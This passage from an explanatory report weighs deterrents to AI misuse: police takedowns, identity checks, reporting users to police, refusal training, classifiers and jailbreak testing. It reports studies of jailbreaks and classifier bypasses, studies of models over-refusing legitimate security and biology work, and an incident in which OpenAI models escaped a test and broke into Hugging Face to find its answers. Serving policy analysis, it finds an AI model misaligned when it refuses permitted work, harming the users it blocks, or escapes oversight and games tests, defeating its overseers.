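| UK court sentences a man involved in the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

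Collier and colleagues concluded that closing many sites at once worked best. They put less weight on the large drop in October 2018, because it varied widely between countries and other events may have disrupted the market. They also looked for falls in attacks first and for explanations afterwards, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect.

The gains were limited. When one booter closed, others picked up some of its customers. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge.

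The police later tried a much larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, while American and British police arrested seven people. The FBI seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Vu and colleagues measured the results with four separate sets of attack data. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first seizures, but for six weeks at most, and the usual lull around Christmas may explain part of that fall. The second seizures had no significant effect.

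Just over half of the booters seized in the first round came back, typically within a day, but they had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Some operators left the business for good. British police also set up fake booters, which let customers register and then warned them they were breaking the law. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on a hacking forum than researchers had seen five years earlier, so the operations may have changed people's expectations even though the number of attacks recovered.

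Warnings are a cheaper way to change those expectations. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid Google to show a legal warning to young people in Britain who searched for booters. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. They suggest the adverts worked more by correcting the belief that such attacks were harmless and legal than by making punishment seem likely. If so, a similar warning might deter a teenager who thinks a fake nude is only a joke.

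But the result has been hard to repeat. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, compared six European countries whose police ran such adverts with six similar countries that had none. They found mixed effects and no clear short-term reduction across seven campaigns and about two million recorded attacks. They also reviewed experiments in which researchers showed warnings to hackers who had already broken into a computer. The warnings did not reduce the number of break-ins, though they seemed to shorten them. In another experiment, some warnings halved visits to a barely legal pornography site. Warnings may therefore work better on curious people than on committed ones.

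International cooperation may have a longer-lasting effect than a single police operation. Hui, Kim and Wang studied denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, comparing countries that enforced the Budapest Convention with countries that did not. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), enforcement reduced attacks by 11.8% on average and by up to 68.7% in countries that adopted the whole treaty. The larger figure would mean 96 fewer victims per country per day. The gap between enforcing and non-enforcing countries widened over time.

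Countries that joined but opted out of parts of the treaty saw no decline in attacks. One of those parts was the duty to preserve computer data for foreign police, so attackers may have cared whether investigators could follow them across borders. However, attacks increased in countries outside the treaty, which suggests that some attackers chose other victims. The data are also old, and countries that enforce a treaty fully may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

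Anonymous offenders, then, do respond to enforcement. But most of the measured effects lasted weeks rather than years, and police achieved the larger ones by closing services rather than by catching customers. Police could also close nudify apps, though they would have to do it again whenever the apps returned. This approach would work less well against fraudsters who use a mainstream chatbot, because governments are not going to close a service that hundreds of millions of people use lawfully.

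### What identity checks add

An identity check raises the chance of tracing an account to a real person. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify a government-issued ID before using certain advanced models through its API. In the invented example above, suppose such checks raised the chance of tracing an account to a person from 25% to 75%. Convictions would triple, but only to three in 40,000, because most cases would still fail at the earlier steps.

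Checks may deter people more by inconveniencing them and making them feel known. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have gone to a different booter, but many people apparently won't go to much trouble to stay anonymous. Hui, Kim and Wang suggested that governments could similarly require internet cafés to register their visitors.

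Determined offenders can get around the checks by buying a verified account, paying someone else to open one or using a stolen identity. The North Korean workers got past employers' checks, which are usually stricter than those of an online service. A check also proves only who opened an account, and a teenager may be using his father's. If the identity is stolen, the records will point the police to an innocent person, who may have to answer questions about the crimes.

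Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, violent partners and political views that might endanger them, and some would not ask if their names were attached. Copies of identity documents are also valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. Some of those users had sent them only to prove their age.

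These drawbacks are easier to justify for a few dangerous capabilities than for everyday tasks such as writing a letter. A company that sells access to a model with advanced biology skills could reasonably ask which laboratory a customer works for. Someone seeking a biological weapon would then have to deceive the company before getting any help, and the attempt would leave evidence.

### When should a provider tell the police?

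When a provider reports a user to the police, it avoids the steps most likely to fail, because nobody has to wait for a victim to complain or work out which AI account was involved. Suppose a provider detected and reported 10% of frauds, police investigated a fifth of its reports, and it had checked its customers' identities as above. With the same 20% chance of conviction, the overall chance would rise to 0.3%, or one in 333. That is 120 times the original figure, but still far below the 9% needed to deter the fraudster with $20,000.

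US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to police. OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Possessing this material is a crime in itself, so a provider doesn't have to guess what the user will do next. Violent conversations are harder to judge because most people who write about violence are not planning any. US law allows a provider to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but generally doesn't require this.

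A shooting in Canada turned this into a public dispute. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company did not alert the police, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI said after the attack that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

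British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also alleges OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the shooting.

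The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). According to later reporting, the shooter used ChatGPT for tactical advice (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*), and *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) describes that advice. If that account is accurate, the model's own restrictions failed as well.

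Kitson describes the wider disagreement as one between a developer's responsibility to report threats and its duty to keep users' conversations confidential. Those who want more reporting can point out that OpenAI's employees had read the conversations, so software had not missed the warning. And a threshold of imminent danger will exclude many people who are still months from acting, when the police would have the most time to intervene.

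The argument against a lower threshold is that it would affect many harmless people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its monitoring catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the rest. The company would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than 1% of those flagged would be dangerous. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but they can judge only from the conversation. A visit from armed police can be frightening or dangerous, particularly for someone mentally ill. People who fear such a visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they would not mention to anyone else.

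Providers could treat cases differently according to how much they know. A user who names a target, a date and a weapon gives the police something to act on, whereas someone who writes violent fiction does not. For cases in between, a company could ask a specialist to review the account's full history, or contact a local crisis service instead of the police. A crisis service might have been more useful than a prosecutor in June 2025, when the Tumbler Ridge shooter may not yet have committed any crime. Prosecution was impossible after the attack because the shooter was dead.

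## How do built-in restrictions work, and do they hold?

Built-in restrictions can work even when nobody catches the offender, but they have to recognise harmful requests and keep doing so as people look for ways around the restrictions. No single method does this reliably, so developers combine several, a strategy they call defence in depth.

Combining restrictions helps only if they miss different requests. Suppose three restrictions each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses were unrelated, one harmful request in 1,000 would get past all three. If the same disguise worked against all three, they would miss the same requests, and 100 in 1,000 would get through.

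### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can start restricting a model before training it, by filtering documents on dangerous subjects out of the training data. If this works, no prompt can extract knowledge of those subjects, because the model never learned it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In October 2026, AISI reported on data filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. It found that filtering was effective and selective, but might not last if someone fine-tuned the model afterwards. For AI systems more generally, AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described the evidence as early and said it was unclear how precisely filtering could target harmful knowledge.

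Filtering works best on subjects with few harmless uses, but much of biology has many. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model trained without toxicology would be less useful to scientists developing similar drugs. Hacking skills are even harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. A model that can search the web may also be able to look up what the filter removed.

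### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, developers collect many examples of harmful and harmless requests and adjust the model's weights until it tends to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The finished model answers or refuses each request itself, without a separate checking program. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, trains models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer.

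This training gives the model a tendency rather than a fixed rule, and the tendency may not extend to requests unlike the examples. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models are not reliably better at refusing. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks on them succeeded. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort and money its developer had put into them.

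Any test of refusals has to include harmless requests, because a model could stop every attack by refusing everything. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both harmful and harmless requests and tests whether common jailbreaks get past their refusals.

### Checking requests and answers with classifiers

A classifier reads a request, an answer or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service blocks the exchange or sends the request to a weaker model. Because the classifier is separate from the model it protects, it may still catch a prompt that would get a harmful answer from the model.

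Anthropic trains the classifier on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of requests and required about 23% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that requires less computing and is harder to bypass.

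The successor works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a simple formula, converts the numbers that the main model computes as it writes into a score. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. For one open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the question and answer together because some answers look innocent without the question. The final score is a weighted average of the two results.

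The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They counted a bypass as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checks requests and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
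| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower. But these classifiers screen only for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and a service that adds classifiers for hacking or fraud will block more requests.

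The evidence on bypasses is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious bypass, after 30 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so the improvement is probably real but is based on very few discoveries. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a subject, for the final system. Skilled testers outside the formal programme did find them for the two-classifier system in the third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, which sells the models these classifiers protect.

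In another test, Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. Only about 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against a probe alone. But because the attacks were recorded, this didn't test the probe against determined people who could adapt to it.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. In one experiment, a model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one type of attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

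### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives a score, and the developer has to decide how high a score justifies blocking a request. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, and its classifier scores each from 0 to 1. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| The service blocks scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
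|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 200 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, about 4.5 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only 90 more harmful requests and blocks 19,000 more harmless ones, about 211 for each. The last few harmful requests look most like ordinary ones, so stopping them means blocking many more harmless requests.

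Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. In an account of the hacking classifiers on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers much more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as breaking into a network to test its security, which professionals do legally every day.
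- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging a program or studying for a security qualification.

Anthropic intended the classifiers to block the first two categories entirely. They also blocked a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, and some benign requests by mistake. High-risk requests are the hardest to judge, because the text of a request doesn't prove that the network's owner has agreed to a test.

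The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the threshold gives the user access to material in the margin, which is probably harmless. To reach the dangerous material, a jailbreak has to shift the classifier's score much further.

A better classifier can both miss less misuse and block fewer harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, biology requests triggered it about 85% less often. For a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Some of that drop came from a policy change that let people use the model to find software flaws, though still not to write code that exploits them.

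These hacking classifiers would not affect the voice-cloning fraudster. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside their scope unless they involve malicious software, and leaves them to other safeguards.

### Watching accounts over time

Monitoring can reveal a harmful project whose individual requests look ordinary, as in the 2025 hacking campaign. The developer searches stored conversations for suspicious patterns and alerts its staff when it finds one. They can then close the account, improve a classifier or contact the police.

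Monitoring requires data that many business customers would prefer the developer not to keep. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it hold their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but defends it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks. With Fable 5.1, the company announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls.

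The main weakness of monitoring is that it often catches misuse too late. By the time a pattern is visible, the model has already given some of the answers. That may be soon enough to interrupt a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks, but it won't recover instructions someone has already copied. A person can also split a project across several AI companies so that none sees all of it.

### Keeping stronger models for vetted users

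Developers increasingly decide how much to restrict a model by testing what it can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how the leading AI companies that make up the forum set capability thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it would, for the first time, treat a model from its "Instant" line as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology and apply the corresponding safeguards.

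A developer that thinks no safeguard is good enough for general release can restrict a model to people it has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released the next model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with strong classifiers added, went to the public. When a Fable 5 classifier detects a risky request, a weaker model answers it instead.

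Anthropic has since opened a similar programme for life scientists. Applicants who supply evidence of their identity and profession get a model that blocks fewer requests. That evidence provides some of the context that a classifier lacks.

People can get around vetting in the same ways as other identity checks. Vetting also tends to favour large organisations with an established reputation over independent researchers who may do equally useful work. And it protects the public only until someone else releases a similarly capable model with weaker restrictions.

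### How hard are they to break?

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to jailbreak models had risen sharply, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to jailbreak the first, but more than seven hours and a new method to jailbreak the second. AISI expected a novice to need far longer, which is encouraging if the person seeking a biological weapon has no skill with AI. But biology is among the best-defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find.

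Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. In February, AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring, according to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because of a problem with the version OpenAI supplied.

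For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models in July. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

Finding a universal jailbreak, a method that worked in every subject tested, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

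These sums would discourage only some people. In the deterrence formula, the price of a jailbreak adds to the cost of an offence, but an attacker who can reuse the jailbreak pays only once. A criminal who demands ransoms of $500,000 could afford $14,000, or could choose the model that costs $58 to jailbreak if it is good enough for what he wants. FAR.AI describes its figures as optimistic, since an expert who learned from each failure could find many more jailbreaks. Anyone could find some of the successful methods on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

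AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread, though it doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare for attacks. The delay is useful only if the most capable models are well defended and defenders use the time.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. Anthropic had since doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Outside testers and government agencies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed at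 launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Three days later, Anthropic received the US order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

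The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the most likely legal basis was the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power to stop computer chip sales to particular customers in China, but it had never used it so broadly. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

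The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small and much older Haiku 4.5.

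Anthropic concluded that the method exposed nothing unique to its most powerful models. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

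The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension began.

The 99% figure shows that a developer can close a known gap in about two weeks, but it does not measure how the classifier performs against unreported methods. FAR.AI's results later that month are better evidence of that, because FAR.AI tried many different attacks.

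### What standard should a restriction meet?

Anthropic objected to the suspension mainly because of the standard it implied. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people, no leading company could release a new model. It wanted the government to ask how much harm the jailbreak made possible beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools, which researchers call marginal risk.

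The government's silence makes its side harder to assess, but there is a reasonable case for caution. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release, and the company expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who learned of a partial bypass three days after launch could not know whether a worse one would follow. He also could not rely on the comparison with weaker models, which Anthropic ran itself and published only later.

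The two sides were closer on principle than the dispute suggests, since Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases as long as it acts under a law with clear and transparent procedures. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and no specific explanation. If its account of the tests is right, the suspension took a useful model away from defenders, while attackers could still get the same help elsewhere.

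If developers judge marginal risk by comparing their models with others on the market, they can use one badly protected model to excuse weak safeguards in their own. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that avoids this problem by requiring every leading model to withstand known types of attack that other developers already defend against. A government could use this standard to judge whether a company had taken the precautions available to it, but not whether those precautions were enough for a particularly dangerous model.

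### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on which jailbreaks are emergencies. The draft asks four questions about each one:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
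- How easily could an attacker learn of it?

The answers produce a score from CJS-0 (no practical danger) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents several times the danger of the one below. Reviewers may raise the score if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever the answers to the other questions. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

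By this rule, the method that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably also score zero, if Anthropic's tests were accurate. Using the scale therefore largely means accepting the company's position in the dispute. It would still have given officials specific claims to check, such as whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, modelled on the one security specialists use for software flaws.

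Developers can rate only the jailbreaks they hear about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security problems. Anthropic now accepts reports from anyone about jailbreaks of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and lets researchers warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. But it doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme doesn't cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons.

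## What do built-in restrictions cost people who mean no harm?

A restriction that withstands every jailbreak can still do more harm than good if it blocks too many honest users. Most people who ask a chatbot about viruses or passwords have ordinary reasons for asking. When a model refuses, they lose time or go without an answer they needed. This harm is easy to overlook because a student who gives up on a question usually tells nobody, while a successful attack makes the news.

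### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell express the Misuse-Use Tradeoff as a formula for judging whether a restriction is worth its cost:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

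Here, a "use" means a legitimate use, and the "effect" is the share of the harm or value that the restriction removes when it catches something. The formula simplifies to the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction, not counting the cost of building and running it.

Anderljung and Hazell's equation for the targetedness ratio divides the percentage fall in harm by the percentage fall in the value of use, but they invert the fraction when they define it in prose. They also write that a higher ratio makes a stronger case for a restriction, which is true only of the equation, so that is the version to follow.

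A total ban stops all misuse and all legitimate use, so its targetedness ratio is 1. It is worthwhile only if the value ratio is above 1, meaning the technology does more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell put DeepNude, a "nudify" app, in this category. A general chatbot has far more legitimate uses than misuses, so a restriction on it has to be well targeted.

The formula also has to include effects on people other than the user. If developers keep academics away from advanced models, for example, society learns less about the models' flaws. But preventing misuse can also make a service better for everyone. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email much less useful.

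### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one. The ratio is this high, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time, because so few of the requests are harmful.

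The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 990 | 99,990 | 101 |
| Classifier catches 90% of harmful requests | 900 | 99,990 | 111 |
| Classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests | 990 | 9,999 | 10 |
| 10,000 of the 10 million requests are harmful | 9,900 | 99,900 | 10 |
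| Classifier checks only 100,000 requests on a risky subject, which include all 1,000 harmful ones | 990 | 990 | 1 |

A classifier flags far fewer harmless requests for each harmful one it catches if it makes fewer errors on harmless requests or checks only the subjects where misuse is concentrated. Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes this ratio. A narrow classifier for biological weapons can therefore be much better targeted than a broad one for anything that looks suspicious.

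Whether 101 harmless blocks is too many depends on how much each harmless request is worth and how much harm each harmful one would do. If an average harmless request is worth $1 to the user, and a block destroys all of that value, the classifier in the original example is worthwhile only if each harmful request would have done more than $101 of harm on average. Suppose one harmful request in ten leads to a fraud that does $2,500 of harm. The average is then $250, so the classifier is worthwhile. If only one in 50 does, the average is $50, which is too low to justify the blocks.

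Suppose that one harmful biology request in a million leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The average harm is then $10,000 per harmful request, which would justify blocking thousands of harmless questions to stop one harmful request. But nobody knows the probability, and with an estimate a hundred times lower, blocking that many would not be justified.

The break-even point also depends on what happens after a block. If a weaker model answers instead, as happens with Anthropic's Fable 5, harmless users might lose only a tenth of the value. The break-even point would then fall from $101 to about $10, as long as the weaker model doesn't help the people the classifier is meant to stop. If half of the blocked misusers get the same help elsewhere, the break-even point doubles.

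These averages don't show how unevenly restrictions affect users. Even with a 1% error rate, half of all computer security requests would fail if they made up 2% of requests and all the errors fell on them. A security engineer would then run into the restriction constantly, while someone who writes poetry with a chatbot might never notice it.

### What a request leaves out

Classifiers make these mistakes partly because the information they need is often missing from the request. A fraudulent email may read exactly like a marketing email but differ in who sends it and whether the offer is real. Similarly, Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against.

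Judging a request by its words can block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell describe an image filter that might refuse a prompt containing "breast stroke" but accept one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Better classifiers make fewer of these mistakes because they analyze whole passages rather than keywords. But they still can't tell from a request whether a network's owner has agreed to a security test, which a court could establish from contracts and witnesses.

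A court also judges an act that someone has already committed. When a person first asks a chatbot about poisons, he may not have decided to do anything, so even someone who knew everything about his situation could not tell whether the request was harmful.

A few requests can be judged with almost no context. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of producing child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the circumstances. For most other subjects, they find that people closer to the final use can draw finer distinctions because they know more about it. A hospital that offers its doctors a chatbot knows that the users are doctors, while the company that trained the model may not. But the hospital then has to check the requests itself, and it may have neither the staff nor much reason to do it well.

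### How often do models turn away security workers?

Computer security is a hard case for built-in restrictions because defenders need to study attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The organisers had approved the exercise, so every request came from a legitimate defender, but the models still refused 12.2% of the requests.

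| Requests from student defenders | Refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Without attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without a statement that the user was authorised | 11.6% |
| With such a statement | 21.8% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

The models refused most often on some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about closing security gaps and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading ordinary activity logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

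Oddly, models were more likely to refuse a request when the user claimed to be a defender, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team". When Campbell and colleagues removed such statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have been part of the cause. One explanation they offer is that attackers often pretend to be security researchers, and models have learned to associate such claims with attacks. Suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because anyone can make the claim, but making it is hardly evidence of guilt.

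The study probably overstates how often the models refused outright. It counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, and it used software that identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. Requests with attack vocabulary may also have asked for riskier things, so the words may not explain the whole difference. The models also date from 2024.

Complaints about newer models are similar, although harder to measure. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with an unusually wide safety margin, it said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that would include many people who never asked about security or biology. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of security researchers at IBM, complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security specialist,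 Matt Suiche, found that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

Biologists lost more. Even after Anthropic made its biology classifier far more precise in August, the classifier still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic defends the broad block by saying that it would otherwise have held back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On that view, biologists would have had to wait anyway, and the block let everyone else use the model sooner.

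### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. The agent turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were looking for the answers to it. Nobody had told them to attack the company, so the attack was a malfunction, not misuse. But the response to it shows how restrictions can hinder a defender in an emergency.

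Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to work out what an intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. With AI help, the analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

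The first account did not name the models that refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that a later, longer account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

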